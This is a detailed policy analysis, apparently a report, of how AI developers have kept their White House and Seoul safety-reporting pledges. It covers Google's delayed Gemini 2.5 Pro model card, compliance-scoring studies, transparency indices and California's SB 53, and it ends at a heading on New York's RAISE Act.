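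Anyone judging companies against the Seoul commitments has to assess these trends separately, because a company can report more fully on how it follows its framework while the framework requires less of it. The Seoul commitment to explain changes publicly was meant to make such weakening visible.

Microsoft's 2026 change log gives an incomplete account of the company's revisions. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat its deeper assessments at least every six months, but in 2026 it promised to repeat them only after material changes to a model's risks. In the log, it describes this as "adjusting the cadence" to match emerging industry standards, without mentioning that the assessments may become less frequent. The log also has no separate entry for one improvement, the new promise about third parties, which presumably falls under "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

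### How far Seoul shaped the frameworks

The dates are strong evidence that the Seoul commitments led companies to publish frameworks. Five companies released their first framework in the month of the deadline, and xAI released a draft. If they had followed their own schedules, they would probably have published at different times over the nine months between the summits.

Microsoft writes that its framework "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments, which credits them as the cause. Amazon describes its framework as "consistent with" its endorsement of the commitments and links to their text. Amazon's wording is weaker evidence that the commitments led to the framework, since a company could say the same of one it had already planned.

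All twelve companies on METR's list of published frameworks signed the Seoul commitments. None of the six companies that signed only the White House commitments is on the list, and the Future of Life Institute found no framework from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which signed neither. This rough comparison overstates the effect of the Seoul commitments, because companies that intend to write a framework are more likely to promise one, and some of the companies that didn't sign don't build frontier models. But it is consistent with the dates and with Microsoft's account.

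The Seoul pledge had less influence on what the frameworks contain. Much of their structure came from the developers that had published first. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, and deploys only those whose final rating is medium or below. OpenAI had used the same scale and rule in 2023. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" closely resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". The Seoul text allowed these choices but did not require them.

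The companies also do not appear to have written their disclosure clauses to carry out paragraphs VII and VIII of the Seoul text. All eight had accepted those paragraphs, but their clauses range from Amazon's promise to publish at every frontier launch to Naver's account of its internal committees. Clauses written to carry out the same paragraphs would have more in common. Microsoft's exceptions are the best sign of borrowed wording, but Microsoft left out the test that would have limited them. Companies often protect trade secrets and dangerous details this way, so Microsoft may not have needed the Seoul text as a model.

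Anthropic maintains a web page that lists its actions beside its voluntary commitments. Few companies make their compliance so easy to check, but readers can't tell from the page whether a commitment caused the action listed next to it. Anthropic's framework, for example, predates the Seoul summit.

Legislation influenced later revisions more than the Seoul pledge did. Microsoft repeated in 2026 that its framework began with Seoul, but in its change log it attributed the update to the European Union's code of practice and to new laws in California and New York.

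## Checking whether a model's release met the pledges

A safety framework describes what a developer intends to disclose, but outsiders can only check whether it kept its pledges once it releases a model. The check has six steps:

1. Confirm that the developer had signed the pledge by the release date and that the model is within its scope.
2. Fix the date of the public release.
3. Find the first model report.
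4. Count the days between the release and the report.
5. Mark the report against the White House checklist, and look for the account of outsiders' involvement that the Seoul commitments require.
6. Examine any exception the developer claims.

The first two steps depend on each other, because a model at the frontier in March can be behind it in April. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much each step can affect the result.

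### Gemini 2.5 Pro's scope and release date

Google had already signed both sets of commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged that the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model.

Google's own figures support that judgment. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives competitors' scores on ten benchmarks, and Gemini led on seven of them when each model had a single attempt. It trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at software engineering, GPT-4.5 at factual questions, and two other models on a coding test. The July 2023 text covers models that are "overall more powerful" than the rest, which doesn't require a lead on every test. Gemini also meets the Seoul definition, which is broader.

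The release date is harder to settle because Google called the model "experimental". On 3 April, according to TIME, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said the report was missing because the model was experimental. Doshi said Google released experimental versions in a limited way to gather feedback and would publish a model card when the production version launched. But days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

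The White House pledge applies to "public releases" and has no exception for trial versions. People using a trial version need to know the model's limits at least as much as other users do, so the release should be dated to 25 March. Google didn't follow Doshi's rule, since it published the first model card while still calling the model a preview.

A later release date could also have taken the model out of scope. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, and it beat the March version of Gemini on five of the seven benchmarks for which Google later published both scores. If Gemini's public release came after that, and "current industry frontier" means the frontier on the day of release, Google could have argued that the March version was no longer ahead. A developer that could choose a model's release date by changing its label would have some control over whether it owed a report.

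### The delay before each document

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model without a model report |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google expands the card to 17 pages, with results on dangerous capabilities |
| 9 May | 45 | Google updates the card to cover a new preview version |
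| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a technical report on the model family |
| 29 August | 157 | Lawmakers accuse Google of breaking the Seoul commitments |

The first model report came after 22 days, and the first results on dangerous capabilities came after 34. Both delays are worth recording, because a developer could shorten the first by publishing a nearly empty report.

The first card was short. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages, while TIME counted eight. Kahn and Nolan quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called the card "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency.

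### The model card against the checklist

| Item | First card, 16 April | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Met, with scores on twelve benchmarks | Met |
| Limitations | Arguable: general weaknesses of AI models, plus needless refusals and a "preachy" tone | Little change by 9 May |
| Appropriate uses | Met, but thinly: applications that need reasoning, coding, mixed media or long inputs | No change by 9 May |
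| Inappropriate uses | Not met | Arguable: by 9 May, a list of harmful content that Google tries to prevent |
| Safety evaluations | Partly met: five automated tests, but no results on dangerous capabilities | Met from 28 April |
| Societal risks | Not met | Met in June, with findings on bias |
| Results of adversarial testing | Not met | Partly met by 9 May, met in June |
| Red-teaming and safety procedures | Arguable: internal testing and safeguards, with nothing on outside testers | Met in June, without the testers' names |

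The safety scores in the first card were hard to interpret. Google reported only how each score had changed since Gemini 1.5 Pro. The share of text responses that broke its safety policies had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, for example, but Google didn't give the share itself. When Google rescored the same March model with revised tests, the improvement grew to 7 points on text and shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8 on images. Google warned that the two sets of figures weren't comparable.

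The missing results on dangerous capabilities were a more serious gap. Google said it had run tests under its safety framework but left out the findings. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) shows that the March model reached none of the framework's critical levels, but reached the early-warning threshold for assistance with cyberattacks. Google sets such thresholds well below the critical level, which a model reaches in this case if it helps cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up work on safeguards.

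The public therefore used the model for at least 34 days before learning that it had set off a warning. The White House exception would have allowed Google to withhold details that could help an attacker, but Google instead told reporters that the model was experimental and that a report was coming. Because Google published the findings in April, it would struggle to show that disclosing them in March would have been irresponsible.

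Google also described red-teaming by specialists and by software in the first card, but said its published scores came from neither. The red-teaming results appeared in *Gemini 2.5*, the June technical report. In one exercise, outside experts played attackers planning a chemical or biological operation. They found that the model's information was often accurate, but its steps were too broad to enable an attack. The report also supplies the missing information on bias, finding that the models were more likely to make unfounded inferences about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin.

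Google told Fortune that it would publish a full report only "once per model family". This policy wouldn't satisfy the White House pledge if a later member of the family surpassed the frontier again. Bankston worried about versions adapted for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original. That is a real safety concern, but the pledge covers such a version only if it is more powerful overall than the frontier.

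### The lawmakers' letter and Google's reply

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Sixty lawmakers from the UK Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had signed it. The online version of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 names.

The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone can use is deployed "in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment that way, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and say which government agencies and other outsiders test each model, and when.

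Google denied the charge. In April it had called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". In August a spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said the UK government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers rigorously checked its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported the same defence.

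Parts of the letter were imprecise or out of date. Its signatories wrote that a minimal model card appeared a month after the release, but the delay was 22 days. They also didn't mention the June report, which covers outside testing at some length. PauseAI's background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, is more careful. In it, the group accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders take part.

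### The argument over timing

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, objected to the criticism soon after the letter appeared. He pointed out that a promise to report a model's capabilities publicly doesn't require a company to do so on the day of release, and that the White House reporting pledge has the same gap. He also thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, because he believed most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. He added that Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing test results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse.

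He is right about the wording, so the 22-day delay doesn't clearly breach either pledge. The same reasoning applies to the gaps in Google's first model card, because Google filled most of them later.

Others in the discussion replied that people ordinarily take a promise to inform the public to mean informing them in time to be useful, and that a company that wanted two months could have said so when it signed. This is a good argument about what the public could fairly expect, and it fits the White House pledge's stated purpose. But it doesn't establish a number of days, so anyone who counts three weeks as a breach has to supply the limit themselves.

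A same-day rule would have drawbacks too. One participant preferred a limit of a month after release, because a stricter one might push companies to rush their tests and lead safety staff to prioritize badly. Under a one-month limit, Google's first card, published 22 days after release, would have been on time, but its dangerous-capability results would have been three days late. OpenAI's Deep Research, an online research tool, would also have met the limit. TIME reports that OpenAI published its safety report 22 days after the February 2025 launch.

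Stein-Perlman partly conceded when others pointed out that the complaint went beyond lateness. Google hadn't stated which outsiders had tested the model, and had confirmed to TIME that the UK institute received the model only after release. He apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything, and agreed that on balance Google hadn't fully complied with the Seoul commitments. He added that perhaps he just didn't care much about those particular commitments.

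### Testing before release and the role of governments

Whether Google broke paragraph I depends on what it had tested by 25 March. Bankston suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety testing when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but he also considered that it might have finished and withheld the results.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Google tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release. On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had completed development and "assurance" evaluations before release, the latter by staff outside the team that built the model. It didn't mention the tests for dangerous capabilities. In the first model card, Google included those tests among evaluations held "prior to release", but in the May version it dropped that phrase and described the tests separately.

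Google also wrote in May that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google designed its thresholds so that if one model stays below the warning level, it can assume that models built before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. Such a forecast is a form of risk assessment, and this one was correct. But if Google relied on the forecast alone for the dangerous capabilities, it released 2.5 before finding out that the model had reached a warning level. The charge that Google skipped a required assessment is therefore plausible but unproven.

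The charge about government testing has less support in the texts. Under paragraph I, companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and home governments are listed as only one possible source. Google's home government is the US government, so even a strict reading wouldn't require Google to give the model to a British institute. In the White House commitments, companies promised to draw on independent experts for red-teaming, but the commitments don't mention government tests before release.

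A separate agreement covered early access for governments. Computer Weekly reported that four major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before deployment, and that by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given the British institute the agreed access. A critic who wants to hold a company to a promise of early government access should start from that agreement and check whether the company was one of the four.

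The charge under paragraph VIII is the strongest, because that duty has no exception. Google's first card didn't mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, and it didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

The June report met much of the duty. Google explained that it paid civil society and commercial groups to test the model, chose them for their expertise, let them design their own methods, and gave them several weeks of access. It didn't name the groups, but this isn't clearly a breach, because Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how" outsiders are involved. Google still didn't say whether any government had taken part. It confirmed the UK institute's role only in August, when it also named three other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode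 and Vaultis.

The lack of a deadline is a weaker defence here, because Google had already published an account of its outside testing that left out a kind of participant paragraph VIII names. A fair reader could conclude that Google was in breach from June, at the latest, until the end of August. The outside groups had also tested a preview from May rather than the version Google finally put on general sale, so readers can learn little from the report about outside scrutiny before the March release.

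This episode is also evidence about whether the pledges affect what companies disclose. The first card came a week after Nolan and Kahn accused Google of breaking its promises, but Google had announced on 2 April that a report was coming, so the article may have made no difference. The testers' names are a better example, because Google gave them to a journalist reporting on a letter based on the Seoul text. The pledge gave critics specific grounds for demanding the names, though it hadn't led Google to volunteer them.

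### GPT-4.1 and the limits of the frontier test

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, initially only for software developers. It published no system card and didn't plan to. "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model," a spokesperson said, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI had signed the same pledges as Google, but there is a delay to count only if those pledges covered GPT-4.1.

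Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI defended its position by citing its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Both came out two days after GPT-4.1, so they weren't part of the released frontier at its launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro was part of it, so it supports OpenAI's position better. In Google's May comparison, GPT-4.1 trailed the March version of Gemini on all six benchmarks for which both had scores. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3 percent and Gemini 84 percent.

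GPT-4.1 didn't match the most advanced models at its release, so OpenAI didn't have to publish a report under the Seoul definition, or under the July 2023 White House text if that text refers to the frontier on the day of release. The White House text would have required a report only if it set a permanent boundary at the models of July 2023. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, so the model would easily have exceeded that boundary.

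The day-of-release reading is more natural for a pledge about the "current" frontier, but it can leave increases in risk unreported. In its system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI had found certain risks below its limits. It then released GPT-4.1, a more capable model, without a system card, so the public couldn't tell whether those risks had grown. In May OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and a smaller version to everyone. This gave many more people a reason to want a report, but neither pledge's scope depends on the number of users.

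OpenAI promised test results for major deployments in a version of its own framework dated 15 April, one day after the launch, so the promise didn't cover the launch. It could arguably apply to the May rollout, if OpenAI counted that as major.

### Grok 4, Muse Spark and different sets of promises

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and on 29 August TIME reported that the company had yet to publish any safety report for it. xAI's model card for Grok 4 carries the date 20 August, which shows why the third step needs care: the date on a document isn't always the date on which the public could read it. Counting from the last day of July, the delay was at least 20 days if the card came out on its cover date, and at least 29 if TIME was right.

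Only the Seoul text applies to xAI, which never signed the White House commitments. If Grok 4 matched the best models of the time, that text committed xAI to publicly describing the model and its risk assessment, but set no deadline. TIME's report is therefore stronger evidence that xAI was late than that it broke its pledge. The clearer failure was xAI's overdue framework, which was still a draft when the company released Grok 4.

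In June 2026, Meta had no detailed model spec for Muse Spark. Meta promised such a description of intended behaviour in its own framework, but neither the White House nor the Seoul pledge requires one. In Seoul, Meta promised to adhere to the commitments in paragraphs I to V, and a company can miss a promise in its own framework without breaking any of those. The missing spec is therefore a reason to ask whether Meta followed its framework. A test against the pledges would have to start from Meta's published model reports.

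## Scoring companies against the pledges

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published a study that used the same test to compare all sixteen White House signatories on all eight commitments. It is the fullest attempt to score companies against either set of pledges. The nearest equivalent for the Seoul commitments is The Midas Project's tracker.

### How the study works

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage of the White House text and answered yes or no. Each commitment has two to seven indicators. Public reporting has the most, so it makes up almost a quarter of a company's total score.

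The researchers looked at each company's flagship model or system, using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company could determine its own score by what it chose to publish. After collecting the main documents by hand, they asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator, and read the pages it returned. They scored an indicator yes if they found enough public evidence that the company had done what the passage promises, and no otherwise, so a company that scored no may still have done so.

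The team's two scorers agreed on about 76 percent of their decisions. If they had each given yeses at random, at the same rate as in the final scores, they would have agreed about half the time. That puts them roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so another team might well score some companies differently.

The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Of the eight commitments, companies did best on watermarking (92 percent), followed by public reporting (64 percent), research into societal risks (55 percent) and sharing information (53 percent). They scored about 35 percent each on red-teaming, helping with society's greatest challenges, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and they scored lowest on securing model weights.

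The watermarking figure is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to eight companies, including Anthropic and IBM, whose flagship products generated no audio or images. Without those 32 marks, the overall average falls to 50 percent. The public-reporting scores include no default marks.

### What companies reported

| Public-reporting indicator | Companies credited, out of 16 |
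|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Societal risks | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

These add up to 72 out of a possible 112 marks, which gives the average of 64 percent. Companies earned 86 percent of the marks on the first four items, which describe the product and how to use it, but 35 percent on the last three, which concern the harm it might do.

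Companies have their own reasons to publish the first kind of information. Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage them to report capabilities, and a list of banned uses helps a company defend itself when a customer misuses its product. Safety tests cost money and their results can embarrass the company, so the three safety items are a better test of the pledge's influence. A company that gets a yes on one of them might have been disclosing that information already, but a no shows that the pledge hadn't secured the disclosure by the end of 2024.

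| Score | Companies | Indicators without credit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 (100%) | Anthropic | None |
| 6 of 7 (86%) | Amazon, Google | Adversarial testing |
| 6 of 7 (86%) | IBM, Nvidia | Safety evaluations |
| 5 of 7 (71%) | OpenAI | Limitations, appropriate uses |
| 5 of 7 (71%) | Meta | Societal risks, adversarial testing |
| 5 of 7 (71%) | Microsoft | Safety evaluations, societal risks |
| 5 of 7 (71%) | Cohere | Safety evaluations, adversarial testing |
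| 4 of 7 (57%) | Salesforce, Stability AI | All three safety items |
| 3 of 7 (43%) | Adobe, Inflection | All three safety items, appropriate uses |
| 3 of 7 (43%) | Palantir, Scale AI | All three safety items, limitations |
| 1 of 7 (14%) | Apple | Everything except capabilities |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI received credit for all three safety items, and seven companies received credit for none. Wang and colleagues found that Scale AI, which sells safety testing to other developers, had written about the limitations of other companies' models but not about those of Donovan, its own system for military and intelligence planning.

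Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, so it had much less time than the others. Its score also looks harsh in places. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for safety evaluations, although it had published results on its models' responses to adversarial prompts and people's ratings of how harmful the output was. They also gave it no credit for adversarial testing, because Apple described its red-teaming without the findings. Apple could reasonably argue that its results on adversarial prompts were such findings.

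### Microsoft's score, worked by hand

Wang and colleagues chose Phi-4, a small language model, as Microsoft's flagship. They gave it a yes for capabilities because its technical report contains benchmark results, and a yes for limitations because the report discusses weaknesses such as a narrow range of skills. It received two more because its model card lists both intended and out-of-scope uses, and a fifth because the technical report describes what red-teamers found.

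Microsoft missed the other two indicators because its safety results covered no severe risks and Wang and colleagues found nothing on societal risks. It therefore met five of the seven, or 71 percent. It also met 17 of the 23 indicators for the other commitments, for a total of 22 out of 30, or 73 percent.

One choice about how to read the pledge can change this score considerably. If any published safety evaluation counted, not only tests for severe risks, Microsoft would rise to 86 percent. Apple, Cohere, IBM and Nvidia would each gain a mark too, and IBM and Nvidia would match Anthropic at 100 percent. The number of companies credited for safety evaluations would double to ten, but the overall average for public reporting would rise only from 64 to 69 percent.

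Microsoft's case also shows that a company can score a "no" without breaking its promise. Phi-4 was not more powerful than the industry's best models, so on a strict reading of the July 2023 pledge, Microsoft did not have to publish a report on it. Wang and colleagues' scores are useful for comparing how closely companies' disclosures matched the pledge's text, but proving a breach would also require showing that the pledge covered the model.

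### OpenAI's lead and the weight of each mark

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, more than any other company, but scored lower on public reporting than IBM, which met only 16 overall. The seven reporting indicators are therefore a better measure of disclosure than the overall ranking.

Every item counts the same, so a company loses as much for not stating a model's appropriate uses as for not testing for severe risks at all. OpenAI missed two items that most companies met, but it met the three that most companies missed. A reader worried about catastrophic misuse would rank OpenAI level with Anthropic, while one who wanted to know where a model works well would rank OpenAI below Stability AI, which met all four descriptive items.

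A yes also doesn't show how much a company disclosed. Google earned a yes for limitations with a short section at the end of its Gemini technical report, and Amazon earned one with a service card that describes the limitations of its Nova models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring may lose valuable information, but they chose it because narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgment.

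None of the indicators covers timing, so a report published months after the model's release would score the same as one published on the day. Google's 34-day delay in publishing dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, would not have lowered its score in a later round.

### Whether the documents match the model

Wang and colleagues scored Google on Gemini 1.0, but for two of its six marks they cite the model card and prohibited-use policy for Gemma, Google's separate family of open models. Without those two marks, Google's public-reporting score would fall from 86 to 57 percent, though it may well have published similar information about Gemini. Google had also released newer Gemini models by the end of 2024, so the score doesn't cover what it disclosed about its latest model at the cutoff.

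Scoring Palantir and Scale AI raises a related problem. Wang and colleagues scored them on software platforms, but a company that builds on other developers' models may have little to report about how those models behave.

Wang and colleagues also report two different averages for model-weight security, 17 percent and 22.9 percent, because they scored Palantir in two ways. In the detailed scores, they gave it all three marks by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. This brings the total to 11 marks out of 48, or 22.9 percent. Elsewhere they list Palantir among the companies that scored zero, which leaves 8 marks, or 17 percent. The lower figure better reflects what companies had disclosed, since Palantir published nothing to earn its three marks.

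Wang and colleagues also give three different overall averages: 52 percent in the abstract of the full study, 54 percent in the abstract of the shorter conference version, and 53.3 percent in the text of both. These differences are small, and they don't affect the public-reporting figures, because the reasons given for each company's marks add up to the same 72.

### Published evidence and actual conduct

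Wang and colleagues point out that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything, so a low score on the others may mean that a company failed to keep its pledge or that it did the work without disclosing it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with government, based on agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

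Scoring from public documents suits the reporting pledge much better, because the companies promised to report publicly. The researchers could still have missed some documents, since they found that companies often remove old ones or bury important ones several layers deep on their websites. But if a research team couldn't find a company's account of a model's limits, ordinary users probably couldn't either, and the pledge was meant to inform them.

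A company also earns its mark for safety evaluations by describing them, whether or not the tests were any good.

Relying on the companies' own assessments would be worse. Eight of the sixteen companies had published some account of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of these accounts. Meta, for instance, counted public releases about its models towards its promise to share information with governments and other companies, but the researchers took that promise to mean sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

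### Why early signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent overall, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. The gap was smaller on public reporting, at 76 percent to 61 percent. All five companies that received credit for safety evaluations had signed in July.

Signing earlier did not necessarily make companies more open. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish before the cutoff, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The White House had started with the leading developers, which already had the models and testing teams needed to carry out the commitments.

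Inflection's results support this explanation. It signed in July but scored 37 percent overall and met three of the seven reporting indicators, much like the weaker September signatories. The other six July companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and took the top six places. Membership may have helped a little, since the Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies keep their voluntary commitments. A simpler explanation for their high scores is that the Forum's members were large developers working at the frontier.

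Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, seventeen months after the first pledge. They didn't score the companies' behavior before July 2023 or any company that hadn't signed. Either comparison would have helped show whether the pledge changed anything.

### The first-anniversary surveys

Two earlier checks came out around the pledge's first anniversary, in July 2024. In one, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented on the answers. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found that companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking and invested in safety research. There was less evidence of progress on information sharing, third-party reports of flaws, and public reporting.

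Wang and colleagues consider their results largely consistent with Heikkilä's, but the two give different impressions of public reporting. Heikkilä found little evidence of progress, while public reporting ranked second of the eight commitments in the later study. This is perhaps because Heikkilä was looking for changes since the pledge, whereas Wang and colleagues gave credit for any adequate document, including kinds a company had always published. A company already publishing model cards in early 2023 could show little progress and still score well. That would fit a pledge that mostly recorded existing practice, although brief replies to a journalist are weak evidence of how much a company had changed.

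The second check, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, called adherence "patchy" and questioned whether self-regulation was working. It cited Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who later debated Google's delay with its critics.

### Transparency scores after 2024

No one has repeated the Wang study on newer models. Two later indices track disclosure by some of the same companies, but neither scores those companies against the pledges.

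*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly assessment led from Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on how open they are about their flagship models. In December 2025 it reported that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, and that companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. The thirteen companies formed three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM in first place (Stanford University, 2025).

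The average score fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and made several existing indicators stricter. It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, so the two averages cover different companies.

Changes in a single company's score are more informative than changes in the average, though the new criteria affect both. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. That 29-point drop is much larger than the average drop of 18, which suggests that Meta did become less open.

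A company could keep the White House reporting pledge in full and still score poorly on this index, because the pledge doesn't require it to disclose training data or computing power. Conversely, IBM led the index without having published the framework for severe risks that it promised in Seoul. The index isn't fully independent of the Wang study, since Rishi Bommasani worked on both and Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the index's first edition.

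The Future of Life Institute comes closer to the pledges in its July 2026 index, but only slightly. Its grade for information sharing draws on ten indicators:

- publication of system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives its model
- publication of a specification of how the model should behave
- reporting under the G7 code of conduct
- the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI
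- the Seoul commitments
- answers to the institute's own survey
- endorsement of an October 2025 statement on superintelligence
- reports of serious incidents and notifications to governments
- openness about extreme risks
- the company's stance on AI safety regulation

Only the fifth of the ten indicators is about either set of pledges, and some of the others measure a company's opinions or its cooperation with the institute. Seven reviewers each gave a company a single grade for all ten, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published only the average grades, so no one can work out from them how a company did on the Seoul indicator. The institute grades tests for dangerous capabilities separately, under risk assessment.

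The table sets the grades from the Future of Life Institute beside each company's promises and its earlier score on the reporting pledge.

| Company | Pledges signed | Reporting indicators met, end of 2024 | Information sharing, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Both | 7 of 7 | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Both | 5 of 7 | B- | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind) | Both | 6 of 7 | B- | C+ |
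| Meta | Both | 5 of 7 | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Seoul | Not scored | D | F |
| xAI | Seoul | Not scored | D | D- |
| Mistral | Seoul | Not scored | D- | F |
| Alibaba | Neither | Not scored | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Neither | Not scored | D- | F |

Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also graded companies that had signed neither pledge, which allows a rough comparison. On information sharing, the three companies that signed only in Seoul (Zhipu, xAI and Mistral) did no better than the two that signed neither pledge (Alibaba and DeepSeek). Zhipu, xAI and Alibaba each received a D, while Mistral and DeepSeek each received a D-. If the Seoul transparency outcome had made its signatories much more open, their grades should be higher than those of the non-signatories, although five companies are too few to rule out a modest effect.

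The four companies that signed both pledges received the four highest grades, but Meta's grade is much closer to the grades below it than to the three above. Meta made the same promises as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the promises can't explain the gap between its grade and theirs.

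## Which promises laws have since replaced

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish much of what they had promised at the White House and in Seoul. New York will require nearly the same from 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act requires some of the same disclosures. None of these laws covers every signatory or every item in the pledges. A pledge still matters when the law doesn't cover the company, the model or the item, or when the law lets the company withhold something it pledged to disclose.

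### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called it the country's first frontier AI safety law. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its disclosure duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

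A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer's report must state the model's intended uses, general restrictions on its use, languages, types of output and release date. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card or model card that contains the required information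 counts as the report.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

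Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Neither pledge required a company to disclose that it had left something out. But the law is more lenient on trade secrets than the Seoul text, which requires a company to weigh commercial sensitivity against the benefit to society, so a developer could redact a trade secret legally and still break its Seoul promise.

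Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A large developer commits a violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks, or doesn't follow its own framework. California can therefore act directly on a broken framework, whereas critics of a broken White House promise had to hope that the Federal Trade Commission would treat it as deception. This also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a framework full of "may", like xAI's, leaves the attorney general little to enforce.

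The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The commitment companies made in Seoul to be open about risk assessments before and during training is still voluntary.

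### New York's RAISE Act

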